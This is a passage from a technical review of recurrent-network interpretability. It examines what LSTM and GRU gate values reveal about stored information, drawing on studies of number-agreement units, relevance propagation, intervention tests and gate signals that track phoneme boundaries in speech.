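Chandar and colleagues go further and remove sigmoid gates altogether. Their non-saturating recurrent unit has a memory vector that changes only by addition and subtraction:

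$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i^{w} - \sum_i \beta_i v_i^{e}$$

The vectors $v_i^w$ and $v_i^e$ determine where the unit writes and erases, and the numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine how much. The network computes all of them without sigmoid or tanh functions. Old memory therefore passes forward at full weight, as in the original LSTM, and the unit erases by subtracting the right amount.

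In Chandar and colleagues' comparison of ten architectures, this unit ranked in the top two on all seven tasks. It scored 95.38% on scrambled digits, compared with 89.86% for an LSTM. On predicting characters in the Penn Treebank, where long-term memory matters less, it needed 1.47 bits per character, compared with 1.48 for the LSTM and 1.45 for a GRU.

The design is prone to instability because nothing bounds its memory. Ohno and colleagues found that it learned their adding task in the fewest updates but diverged on the copy task and on the word-level Penn Treebank. On scrambled digits, their larger LSTM with ordinary sigmoid gates scored 95.71%, compared with 94.76% for this design. The design also provides no number between 0 and 1 that a reader could interpret as keeping or dropping information.

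### The same gates with easier data

Fan and colleagues changed the training data and left the gates alone. Their starting point is a circularity in the usual account of gated networks. Gates protect the gradient over long distances once they have suitable values, but they have to learn those values from the same gradient. For a GRU whose update gate $z_t$ keeps the old state when it is near 1, the gradient on the gate's pre-activation is

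$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t} = \delta_t \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde h_t) \odot z_t(1-z_t)$$

The factor $\delta_t$ is the error signal that arrives from later steps. If it has vanished on the way back, the gate gets almost no gradient, even where the sigmoid is steep. Computing the gates from the current input alone doesn't remove the problem, because every later gate value still multiplies the signal.

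The task was a harder version of the one in which the networks compared the first and last symbols. These two informative symbols now came from one of two groups, and the network also had to report which group. A network that recognises the group but guesses the comparison gets 50% accuracy. GRUs and LSTMs trained only on such examples fell to about that level on long sequences. When a fifth of the training examples had both informative symbols among the last ten positions, they averaged roughly 90% or more on the long-distance sequences, over 25 runs per setting.

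When only one group had short examples, accuracy on the other group also rose, but by less. Ungated networks' accuracy on long sequences stayed near 50% with or without the short examples, even though Fan and colleagues gave them more units in the second condition.

Both conditions used the same sigmoid gate function, so its slope can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. The failed condition lacked an error signal strong enough to train the gates to keep the right information. Uniform and chrono initialization can provide that signal by starting some units with a long memory, and short examples provide it by reducing the number of steps the signal must travel back through.

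### When nothing rewards a sharper gate

These explanations all assume that the network would predict better with a gate near 0 or 1 and that something prevents the gate from getting there. For many gates, that assumption may be false. An ordinary training loss measures prediction error, so a sharper gate lowers the loss only if it improves the predictions. If a unit averages noisy readings and its best forget gate is 0.9, the gradient is zero at 0.9 whatever function produces the gate, so a fast gate would also reach 0.9 and stay there.

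Saturating an output gate can leave the loss unchanged. Suppose an output gate stays at 0.5 for every input. Raising it to 1 and halving every weight applied to the unit's hidden state gives a network with identical predictions. Both networks have the same loss, so training doesn't favor the saturated one. A forget gate is different because its effect compounds over time steps, and no single change to the outgoing weights can undo it.

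A soft gate in a trained network could thus still be moving toward 0 or 1, be blocked because the training signal that would move it there doesn't reach it, or already be at the value that gives the best predictions. Researchers could try to distinguish these cases by training language models whose gates get close to 0 or 1 easily, then recording where the gates settle. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Ohno and colleagues report gate values for their language models. Perplexity improved by only about 3% with both of Gu and colleagues' changes and 0.2% with the fast gate. This suggests that blocked gates weren't hurting those models' predictions much, but we can't tell from it how many gates were blocked.

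These studies tested memory and accuracy, but not whether a gate's value had become a better guide to what its unit kept. A method that improves memory can make that value harder to interpret. In an LSTM with a refine gate, for example, an original gate value of 0.9 can correspond to a half-life anywhere from about 3 to 69 steps, so anyone who examines the network has to record the effective gate instead. A method meant to push gates towards 0 or 1 has to add an incentive that ordinary training lacks, as Li and colleagues do with noise and a low temperature during training.

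## What a single gate value says about the information a unit keeps

Suppose the forget gate of unit $j$ is 0.1 at step $t$, and someone concludes that the network dropped what unit $j$ had stored. The gate value alone establishes only that the unit multiplied its old cell state by 0.1. The conclusion also needs four premises:

- The cell held something worth losing.
- The surviving tenth is too small to affect anything later.
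- The unit doesn't get the same information back, at that step or soon afterwards.
- No other unit holds a copy.

Each premise can fail in an ordinary LSTM, and the gate value is no evidence for any of them.

### What is left in the cell

At each step, a forget gate removes $(1-f_t)\,c_{t-1}$ from the cell, so the amount removed depends on both the gate value and the cell state. A gate value of 0.05 removes 0.019 from a cell state of 0.02. A gate value of 0.7 removes 0.6 from a cell state of 2, about thirty times as much, although only the first gate is saturated.

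A unit can also keep most of its effect on the network when its forget gate is close to 0. Cell states aren't confined to the range from −1 to 1, and a unit that has been counting might hold 12. A forget gate of 0.1 cuts this to 1.2, but the rest of the network receives the cell state only after it has passed through tanh, and the tanh value falls from 1.00 to 0.83. A 90% cut in the cell state therefore reduces the unit's effect on other units by 17%.

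To find out what has become of an earlier input, one has to follow it through all the later gates. Substituting the cell-state equation into itself, starting from an empty cell, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} w_{s,t}\, g_s, \qquad w_{s,t} = i_s \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} f_k$$

The candidate content from step $s$ contributes to the cell state in proportion to the input gate value at that step multiplied by every forget gate value since, so no single gate value determines its weight.

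A unit can clearly keep or lose information even when all its gates have intermediate values. If a unit takes in some content with an input gate of 0.6 and then has ten forget gates of 0.6, the content's weight falls to $0.6^{11}$, or 0.4%, so the content is effectively gone although no gate was near 0. Suppose another unit takes in either 0.9 or −0.9, again with an input gate of 0.6. For the next five steps, the forget gate is 0.85, the input gate is 0.15, and the new candidates never exceed 0.3 in magnitude. The stored part is then still 0.24 or −0.24, while everything added since totals at most 0.17 in magnitude, so the sign of the cell state still shows which value the unit stored.

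In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue that this sum accounts for most of an LSTM's performance. However, the candidate $g_s$ depends on the hidden state as well as the current word, so the weight $w_{s,t}$ applies to whatever the network computed at step $s$, which may include information from much earlier words. Levy and colleagues removed this dependence by computing the candidate from the current word alone, and then simplified the network further. The table gives results for two sizes of language model on the Penn Treebank and for English–German translation, where a higher BLEU score means closer agreement with human translations.

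| Network | Medium model, perplexity | Large model, perplexity | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.2 |
| Candidate from current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.8 |
| Same, without output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.4 |
| Candidate and gates from current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.5 |

Simplifying the candidate reduced performance little or not at all, while removing the gates and memory cell reduced it severely. In the simplified networks, $w_{s,t}$ is the actual weight on word $s$, so Levy and colleagues could plot how long the network retained each word. The language model soon dropped common function words and kept rare, topical words over long distances. A parsing network tended to keep the function words that are useful for syntax. These plots combine all the units into one number per pair of words, so they indicate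 how long the layer as a whole retained a word, but not which units did so. The same weights would be harder to interpret in an ordinary LSTM, because information about a word can drop out of the sum and re-enter through a later candidate.

### Which gate levels are arbitrary

An input gate of 0.4 seems to mean that the unit took in 40% of the new content. But the network could have used 0.8 with almost the same result. If the input gate halves at every step, every weight in the sum halves, and so does the cell state. Doubling the output gate then gives a hidden state of

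$$h_t = 2\,o_t \tanh\!\left(\frac{c_t}{2}\right) \approx o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

as long as the cell state is small. For $c_t = 0.2$, the tanh factor changes from 0.197 to 0.199, a difference of 1%. The next step's gates and candidates depend only on the hidden state and the input, so they hardly change either, and the two versions stay close throughout the sequence. The exchange breaks down for larger cell states. At $c_t = 1$, the factor changes from 0.76 to 0.92. The original output gate also has to be below 0.5, or doubling it would take it past 1.

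What does have a meaning is the ratio between input gates at different steps. The weights of two inputs from steps $s$ and $r$, with $s$ earlier than $r$, compare as

$$\frac{w_{s,t}}{w_{r,t}} = \frac{i_s}{i_r}\prod_{k=s+1}^{r} f_k$$

Halving all the input gates does not change this ratio. An input gate that is 0.8 at nouns and 0.1 elsewhere weights nouns eight times as heavily as other words, and so does one that is 0.4 at nouns and 0.05 elsewhere.

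Halving the forget gate at every step multiplies the weight of an input one step back by a half, two steps back by a quarter and ten steps back by about a thousandth. No constant change to the other gates can restore the original proportions between these weights, so the level of a forget gate over a stretch of steps is a real property of what the unit remembers.

A low forget gate value at a single step may reflect a change in the cell's scale rather than a loss of information. Halving the forget gate at step $t$ halves everything stored before then. If the input gate is also halved and the output gate doubled from step $t$ onwards, the cell uses a smaller scale and its output barely changes. A unit can't do this repeatedly without restoring the scale, because the output gate can't exceed 1.

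### A cell that rewrites its own contents

The hidden state at step $t-1$ feeds into the candidate at step $t$, so a unit can put back what its forget gate removes. Take a unit with an output gate of 1, an input gate of 0.5, a forget gate of 0.8 and a recurrent weight of 1.5 from its own hidden state to its candidate. Leaving out all other input, its cell state follows

$$c_t = 0.8\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\tanh\bigl(1.5\tanh(c_{t-1})\bigr)$$

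The unit's state has two stable values, about 2.25 and −2.25. It keeps whichever sign it starts with, so the unit can store one yes-or-no fact indefinitely. If the unit did not renew its state at each step, a forget gate of 0.8 would give that state a half-life of about three steps.

If the forget gate drops to 0.1 for one step while the cell is at 2.25, the old content shrinks to 0.22, but the candidate still reflects the previous hidden state and adds 0.45, for a total of 0.67. The cell then climbs back above 2.0 within ten steps. The unit therefore keeps the information, even though a gate value of 0.1 looks like an erasure. It would lose the information if the gate stayed at 0.1, because the candidate alone can't sustain it.

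The best-known examples of interpretable LSTM units are based on cell states, so they don't establish how the units' gates behave. Karpathy and colleagues, who also measured saturation, coloured text by the tanh of individual cell states. One cell was active inside quotation marks, including a quotation of about 230 characters. Another started each line at a high value and declined until the next line break. Other cells followed comments, the conditions of if-statements and the depth of indentation.

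These findings describe what the cells contained, and different gate values could produce the same contents. A quotation cell could have a forget gate very near 1, or it could renew its own value like the unit above and have a much lower one. Without renewal, keeping half of a value for 230 steps would take a gate of about 0.997. The declining line-length cell could have a forget gate slightly below 1, or it could keep its old contents whole and subtract a little at each character. Telling these possibilities apart requires the gate values of the same cells, but the paper's saturation plots don't identify which circles belong to the interpretable cells.

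### Units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined both the contents and the gates of units. They tested whether a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to agree with "boy", so the network must keep the information that the subject is singular while it processes the plural noun "cars".

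Lakretz and colleagues first fixed each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing, on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and the verb. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in that position. Each removal greatly reduced accuracy for only one grammatical number, so they call 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit.

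Lakretz and colleagues then worked out what the gates of such a unit should do. At the subject, the forget gate should be near 0 to clear the cell, and the singular unit's input gate should open only if the subject is singular. From then until the verb, the forget gate should stay near 1 and the input gate near 0. The measured gates followed this pattern, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

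This is the strongest evidence that a gate can work as the textbooks describe. "Clear", "write" and "hold" are good descriptions of what the gates do in these units at these positions. But this interpretation doesn't depend on the gate values alone. Lakretz and colleagues already knew from the deletions that the units mattered, and they had a specific prediction for each word of the sentence. Their traces are also averages over many sentences with the same structure, so they show a reliable pattern but not what the gate did in every sentence.

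The study also found that another second-layer unit, 1150, helps set these gates. Its cell state stays positive from the subject to the verb, even across an embedded clause with its own verb, and then drops sharply. Its connections to the number units' forget gates are among the most strongly positive in the network, and those to their input gates are among the most strongly negative. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore helps the number units keep their contents instead of updating them at new nouns.

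### Copies in other units

Deleting either number unit (776 or 988) did not greatly reduce accuracy on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", so other units must also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten in the second layer. Unlike units 776 and 988, these track the most recent noun, so they switch to the wrong number when a noun of the other number intervenes. Deleting all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than deleting random sets of ten units.

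If the singular unit's forget gate had dropped to 0.1 in the middle of an easy sentence, the unit would have lost the number, but the network would still have had it. Conversely, Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two long-range units almost always favoured the right verb, even in sentences where the network as a whole chose the wrong one. They suggest that interference from the short-range units may be a cause. So even when one unit preserves information well, the network may not use it.

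Information can also move within the network. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained simple classifiers to recover the subject's number from the internal values of the same language model. A classifier trained on the cell states at the subject did poorly on those a few words later, but classifiers trained on the words in between worked on most of those words. They infer that the network represents number in at least two ways, one short-lived around the subject and one more lasting afterwards. If so, some units may lose their contents just after the subject because the network has moved the information elsewhere.

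In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case of such a handover in a convolutional LSTM that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each channel of the network's memory is a grid matching the squares of the puzzle, and some channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move in advance. Once the first move is over, the second move is transferred to a short-term channel, and activity in the long-term channel usually falls. Someone looking only at the long-term channel could therefore think the network was losing the plan just as it was about to carry it out.

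### Why relevance methods give gates no credit

Relevance methods estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method most relevant to gates, starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the values that produced it. If the network added those values, each receives a share proportional to its size. There is no obvious way to divide a share between a gate and the signal it multiplies, because their product is zero if either is zero.

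Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving everything to the signal and nothing to the gate:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect before relevance is divided, since it set the size of the product. In the unrolled sum, if no information returns through the candidates, the content from step $s$ receives the share $w_{s,t}\,g_s/c_t$ of the cell's relevance. All the gates are in $w_{s,t}$, so a low forget gate reduces the relevance of everything stored before it, even though the gate itself receives no relevance.

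Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, tested the signal-only rule on networks with a single memory cell that had to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Only those two numbers should count, so the correct explanation is known. In the addition task, the rule assigned them 99.95% of the relevance, while splitting relevance equally between gate and signal assigned them only 54%. In subtraction, the rule was one of two methods whose scores followed both numbers with the correct signs.

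*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that the rule is the same as multiplying the signal by its gradient while treating the gate as a constant. The resulting scores therefore describe what each piece of content contributed given the gate values, but not how the network arrived at those values.

Giving gates no relevance can hide the most important event in a sequence. In another experiment by Arras and colleagues, an agent moved along a line and collected coins, which counted only if the agent had first picked up a moneybag. A modified LSTM without forget or output gates learned to predict the final reward. It stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a unit that counted coins. The signal-only rule assigned no relevance to the moneybag because its influence passed through a gate. Rules that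 gave the gate a share of the relevance did assign some to the moneybag.

Gates may also carry content themselves. The signal-only rule became less accurate on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, which Arras and colleagues take as a hint that the gates were storing the numbers. Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers that recovered grammatical number with 86% accuracy from all the forget gates in the upper layer and 91% from the cell states, in sentences where the language model chose the right verb. This is expected, since the singular unit's input gate depends on the subject's number by design. Hupkes and colleagues warn that using such classifiers on gates requires extra care. A gate affects the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function, so a classifier may find information in it that the network never uses.

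*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) applied relevance propagation to this language model, treating the gates as fixed multipliers. The model was more accurate on sentence types where the subject more often received the highest relevance (correlation 0.65), which supports the view that the subject's content reaches the verb. However, "the" often received as much relevance as the noun after it, although it has the same form in the singular and plural, so a high score doesn't mean that a word supplied the grammatical number.

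The same rule gives unit 1150 no credit for its influence on the number units' memory, because that influence runs through their gates. Yet deleting unit 1150 together with the other units that track syntax made agreement worse. *MambaLRP*, a 2024 method for explaining a more recent kind of recurrent model, instead gives each factor of a multiplicative gate half the relevance. Giving all the relevance to the signal is reasonable for finding out which content survived, but explaining why it survived requires following the gates back to their causes.

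### Tests of the inference

A gate value is a good source of hypotheses. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that average gate saturation changed abruptly at the mark that ended the input. This helped them guess how their networks reversed a sequence, and they then checked the guess against the contents of the networks' external memory.

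The most direct test for a single unit is to change the gate at one step, keep everything else fixed, and run the rest of the sequence. The table lists the results we would expect if a forget gate of 0.1 at step $t$ made the network drop the unit's contents.

| Test | Supports the inference | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the forget gate to 0 at step $t$ | Later outputs stay the same | They change, so the surviving tenth mattered |
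| Set it to 1 at step $t$ | Later outputs shift towards the old content | They stay the same, so the cell held little of use or the network had the content anyway |
| Delete the unit for the whole sequence | Outputs that need the content before step $t$ get worse | They don't, so other units hold copies |
| Repeat on new inputs | The same effects follow whenever the gate is this low | The effects depend on something else |

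The self-renewing unit from earlier would fail the test of setting the gate to 1, because its cell returns to the positive value either way. For a soft gate value such as 0.6, setting the gate to 0 and then to 1 would show whether the unit behaves more like one that erased its contents, one that kept them, or neither.

Rounding every gate in a network to 0 or 1 is a coarser test. It shows whether the network's accuracy depends on intermediate gate values, but if accuracy falls, it doesn't show which units need them.

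Interventions can mislead by pushing a network into states that never occurred in training. To limit this, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero, much as a closed forget gate would, but let the network recompute the channel from the current input and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry plans lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels, so the number of channels changed doesn't fully explain the difference. They also edited the plan channels to make the network choose a different move, which worked in 88% of cases. This supports their labels more strongly than deletion alone because it confirms a specific prediction about what the stored values mean.

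The choice of inputs matters as much as the intervention. Deleting the plural unit from Lakretz and colleagues' language model lowered its accuracy on a mixed collection of natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, while deleting the singular unit made no comparable difference. The singular unit's importance showed only in sentences built from fixed patterns, especially those with a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb.

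## Gate averages that follow boundaries in speech

A gate that moves between 0.60 and 0.65 doesn't act as a switch, but the average of many such gates can still mark events in the input. Suppose each of $J$ gates rises by $\delta$ at an event and otherwise fluctuates with a standard deviation of $s$, and the fluctuations of any two gates have a correlation of $\rho$. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the rise in the average is

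$$\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/J}}$$

If each gate rises by $\delta = 0.05$ and fluctuates with standard deviation $s = 0.15$, the rise in one gate is a third of a standard deviation, far too small to pick out. In the average of 256 gates with independent fluctuations, the same rise is 5.3 times the standard deviation of the average. A correlation of only 0.1 between the gates reduces this to about 1, because averaging can't remove fluctuations that the gates share.

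### A forget gate that peaks at phoneme boundaries

In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) trained an LSTM to generate speech from text. For each 5-millisecond frame, the network receives 601 features of the linguistic context and outputs acoustic features, which another program turns into sound. The network has three feed-forward layers followed by one layer of 256 LSTM units.

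Wu and King averaged the 256 forget gates at every frame of an utterance. The average peaked at the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, and fell roughly in a straight line within each phoneme. They call this "not surprising", because the input features already mark the boundaries.

The input features could explain the slope as well as the peaks. Most are binary, including those for the identities of the current phoneme and its neighbours, so many change at once at a boundary. Others give the frame's position, including its position $p$ within the phoneme, which runs from 0 to 1. A forget gate with a pre-activation of $2 - 1.5p$ falls from 0.88 to 0.62 over the phoneme, almost in a straight line, and jumps back up at the next boundary. A gate could therefore produce the whole pattern from one input feature. Even an untrained network might show something similar,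 but Wu and King don't report a comparison with one.

### Which gates the synthesiser needed

To find out which parts of the LSTM matter, Wu and King trained further networks in which one gate was fixed at 1, and a simplified version with only a forget gate, which uses $1-f_t$ in place of the input gate. They compared the networks on spectral distortion, which measures how far the generated speech is from a real recording, so lower is better. Thirty native English speakers also listened to pairs of synthesised sentences and chose the more natural one, or neither.

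| Network | Distortion (dB) | Preferred the full LSTM | Preferred this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 4.14 | – | – |
| No input gate | 4.18 | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| No output gate | 4.14 | 40.7% | 47.8% |
| No forget gate | 4.68 | 74.3% | 20.3% |
| Forget gate only | 4.19 | 46.5% | 45.3% |

Only removing the forget gate made a statistically significant difference to listeners. Wu and King conclude that the forget gate is the only critical component for this task.

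A cell whose forget gate is fixed at 1 can't forget at all, as in the original 1997 LSTM. The result is good evidence that the synthesiser has to forget, but not that its forgetting has to follow phoneme boundaries. A forget gate fixed at 0.8 would also make the cell forget, regardless of where the boundaries fall, and Wu and King didn't test one.

The input gate raises a different problem, because if a network can do without a gate, it isn't obvious what that gate's values mean in a network that has one. Wu and King trained each variant from scratch, so their result means that the task doesn't require an input gate, but the full LSTM may still rely on the one it has. The level of an input gate is also partly arbitrary, and a network without one can learn to produce smaller candidates instead. The values of a dispensable gate therefore describe how one trained network happened to divide the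 computation among its parts.

The input gate may also duplicate the forget gate. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues that found the two gates were correlated in a speech-recognition LSTM. The forget-gate-only network always weights new input by $1-f_t$. It has half as many recurrent-layer weights as the full LSTM and performed about as well.

### Finding boundaries without labels

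A stronger test of average gates needs a network that doesn't receive the boundaries as input. In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Theirs had 32 recurrent units in its encoder and received only acoustic features, frame by frame. They trained it on TIMIT, a collection of English recordings in which experts marked the phoneme boundaries by hand, but training didn't use those marks.

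Wang and colleagues averaged one kind of gate over all the encoder's units and calculated how much the average $\bar g_t$ changed from each frame to the next:

$$\Delta \bar g_t = \bar g_{t+1} - \bar g_t$$

They predicted a boundary wherever this change exceeded a threshold and was larger than at the frames just before and after. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of a true boundary.

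F1, the usual score for such predictions, combines precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are correct) with recall (the share of true boundaries that the method finds), but it is a poor guide here. A method that ignores the sound and predicts a boundary every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the true ones, because predictions count as correct within 20 milliseconds on either side of a true boundary, a window 40 milliseconds wide. About 55% of its predictions are correct, so its F1 is fairly high, at 71.07. Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009) point out in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure* that such windows cover 45% of the running time of TIMIT, so adding boundaries at random raises the number of hits.

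Their R-value penalises these extra boundaries. Let $H$ be the percentage of true boundaries found and $O$ the percentage by which the number of predicted boundaries exceeds the number of true ones. Then

$$r_1 = \sqrt{(100-H)^2 + O^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{H - O - 100}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|r_1| + |r_2|}{200}$$

The first term is the distance from a perfect result, where $H = 100$ and $O = 0$. The second is the distance from a result with no false boundaries. Predicting a boundary every 40 milliseconds produces about 81% too many, so $r_1$ is about 81, $r_2$ is about −58, and $R$ is about 0.305, or 30.5 on the scale used by Wang and colleagues, who multiply R-values by 100.

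The R-value can also mislead, because a method that ignores the speech can score far above 0. Placing a boundary every 80 milliseconds finds only about half of the true boundaries, but it scores 62.17 because the total number is about right. That score is the baseline for judging the others.

| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors plus gate changes | 83.16 |
| Update gate of the GRU | 82.54 |
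| Clustering of similar frames | 81.61 |
| Forget gate of the LSTM | 79.15 |
| Reset gate of the GRU | 78.94 |
| Errors in predicting the next frame | 76.10 |
| Input gate of the LSTM | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| Output gate of the LSTM | 61.97 |

The forget and update gates did far better than the 80-millisecond guess, and the output gate did no better. The networks learned without labels, so average gate values can follow phoneme boundaries without the network being trained on them. But Wang and colleagues report each signal's score at its best threshold, and finding that threshold requires the true boundaries.

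Clustering, which groups similar stretches of sound without a recurrent network, came within one point of the best gate. That gap is weak evidence that the gate is better, because each method has only one score and there is no measure of variation between training runs. Sound changes at most phoneme boundaries, so any signal that reacts to changes in the sound will tend to find them.

Gate changes were more useful when combined with another signal. Adding them to the errors of a network that predicted the next frame raised the R-value from 76.10 to 83.16, and from 73.65 to 81.54 in noisy recordings. The gate signal came from the same network, so the improvement needed no extra weights. Wang and colleagues explain that some part of the prediction error was always large, which blurred the total, whereas different units' gates tended to change together.

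Later work also suggests that gates are not unique in tracking phoneme boundaries. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) found that the internal activations of WavLM, a speech model trained without transcripts, switch from one phoneme to the next at the boundaries marked in TIMIT. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, still describe simple frame-to-frame change in the spectrum as a "surprisingly strong baseline". In their tests, the best model on TIMIT had an R-value of 89.6, but it learned from labelled boundaries.

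### Whether a boundary means keeping or erasing

The forget gates in Wu and King's synthesiser had their highest average value at phoneme boundaries, so the units kept a larger share of their old contents there than anywhere else. From the textbook description of gates, we would expect the units to clear their memory at these boundaries instead.

Most of the forgetting must therefore have happened inside the phonemes. If the phoneme lasts 16 frames, or 80 milliseconds, the 16 values of the gate that falls from 0.88 to 0.62 multiply to 0.013, so hardly anything stored before the phoneme is left at its end. The high gate value at the next boundary mainly preserves what the unit took in over the last few frames.

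This may be because the input features switch abruptly at a boundary, while speech moves gradually from one sound to the next. Keeping more of the old state for a few frames would smooth the transition. Wu and King didn't test this explanation. They also didn't show the input gates, so the cell could have been taking in a lot of new content while the forget gate was high.

Wang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because similar gate signals seem to mean opposite things in their two architectures. Their boundary rule counts only rises in the average gate. A rise in an LSTM's forget gate means that the cell keeps more of its memory. In their GRU equations, however, the update gate multiplies the new content, so a rise means that more of the old state is replaced. Yet they report that the GRU's gates moved somewhat like the LSTM's forget gate and looked like its input gate inverted.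 Taken literally, this means the LSTM kept its memory at the same moments when the GRU overwrote its own, and both signals located boundaries well.

A simpler explanation may be that the network Wang and colleagues ran used the opposite update-gate convention from their printed equations. Papers differ on whether this gate multiplies the previous state or the new candidate state. If the convention was reversed, both architectures kept more of their previous state at boundaries. The R-values can't show which convention the network used, because they depend only on when the average gate value rises and not on what the gate multiplies.

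The rule also makes the comparison between gates less fair, because it counts only rises. If the input gate mirrors the forget gate, it falls where the forget gate rises, and the rule misses those falls. The input gate's R-value of 70.75 may therefore understate how closely it follows the boundaries. Scoring changes in both directions would show whether the forget gate is the better signal.

Li and colleagues did find the expected low forget gates at clause boundaries in text. *Speaking-Clock Mamba* (Lu and Liang, 2026) uses the same idea to describe a model that matches a transcript to a silent video of someone speaking. The model uses Mamba, a linear recurrent model whose learned step size controls its memory. A large step pushes the forget gate towards 0 and lets in more of the input. Lu and Liang write that a large step resets the state, "as at a transition", and a small one preserves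 it during a sustained sound.

That is a reason for the design, but Lu and Liang don't report how large the steps are at boundaries. Their main addition is a term that adjusts the step according to the phoneme the speaker should have reached, and training can make this term positive or negative. Adding it reduced the average error in locating boundaries from 30.86 to 30.48 milliseconds. The improvement could have come from forgetting more at boundaries, forgetting less, or forgetting more at some phonemes and less at others.

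A close match between a gate's average value and a boundary is therefore evidence only about timing. To find out what the gate does at a boundary, one would have to check whether its value rises or falls and what it multiplies, then hold it constant there and see how the output changes.

### Gate values as signals for other tasks

For some purposes, the timing of gate changes is enough. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Completely Unsupervised Speech Recognition By A Generative Adversarial Network*, used Wang and colleagues' method to start a speech recogniser that learned without transcribed recordings. The gate changes divided each recording into segments, and one network assigned a phoneme to each segment. A second network was trained to distinguish the resulting sequences from phoneme sequences taken from unrelated text, and the first was trained to produce sequences that the second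 would misclassify.

This network got 50.0% of phonemes wrong with the gate-based boundaries, while a nearly identical set-up got 34.3% wrong with TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries. Errors in the boundaries therefore raised the error rate substantially. Chen and colleagues then trained a conventional recogniser on the network's output, used it to redraw the boundaries, and repeated the process, so only the first round relied directly on the gate signal. The conventional recogniser's error rate fell from 39.5% in the first round to 33.1% in the third.

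*Learning Phone Recognition from Unpaired Audio and Phone Sequences* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, reports R-values that rose from 0.72 in the first round to 0.78 in the fourth. Even the last is below the 0.83 that Wang and colleagues obtained from the GRU's update gate. One reason may be that the best threshold can't be chosen without labels. Liu and colleagues also note that wav2vec-U, a system developed at about the same time, finds boundaries without gates. It clusters the activations of a large speech model and marks a boundary wherever the cluster changes.

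Gate averages can also track how long people spend reading each word. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, averaged Mamba's step size over all channels in a layer and compared it with human reading times. In data from 181 people reading stories one word at a time, the best layer's average step size explained 22% of the variation in average reading times. Surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is, explained 21% when calculated with GPT-2.

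The two measures overlap with each other and with simpler ones. Once the analysis included word length, frequency, position and GPT-2's surprisal, adding the best layer's step size raised the explained share only from about 53% to 54%. In an eye-tracking dataset, no layer explained more than 4% of the variation in the time readers spent on a word at first pass.

In many layers, the step size peaked at the start of a sentence. A large step means forgetting, so the direction matches the textbook account. However, the layer of the smaller Mamba model that best predicted reading times for the stories had no such peaks and seemed to respond more to a word's position in the whole story. Treating the average step size as a general sign of forgetting at boundaries would therefore overlook this layer.

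Hydrologists have used gate values in a different way, to describe places. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained one network to predict river flow in 531 catchments, the areas of land that drain into particular rivers. They changed the LSTM so that its input gate depends only on 27 fixed properties $x_s$ of the catchment, such as climate, soil and vegetation:

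$$i = \sigma(W_i x_s + b_i)$$

Each catchment has one set of input gate values that stays fixed throughout the simulation, while the forget and output gates respond to the weather as usual. The input gate controls how strongly each unit responds to the catchment's weather. Kratzert and colleagues treat the set of values as a description of the catchment and report that catchments with similar values are similar in ways hydrologists would expect.

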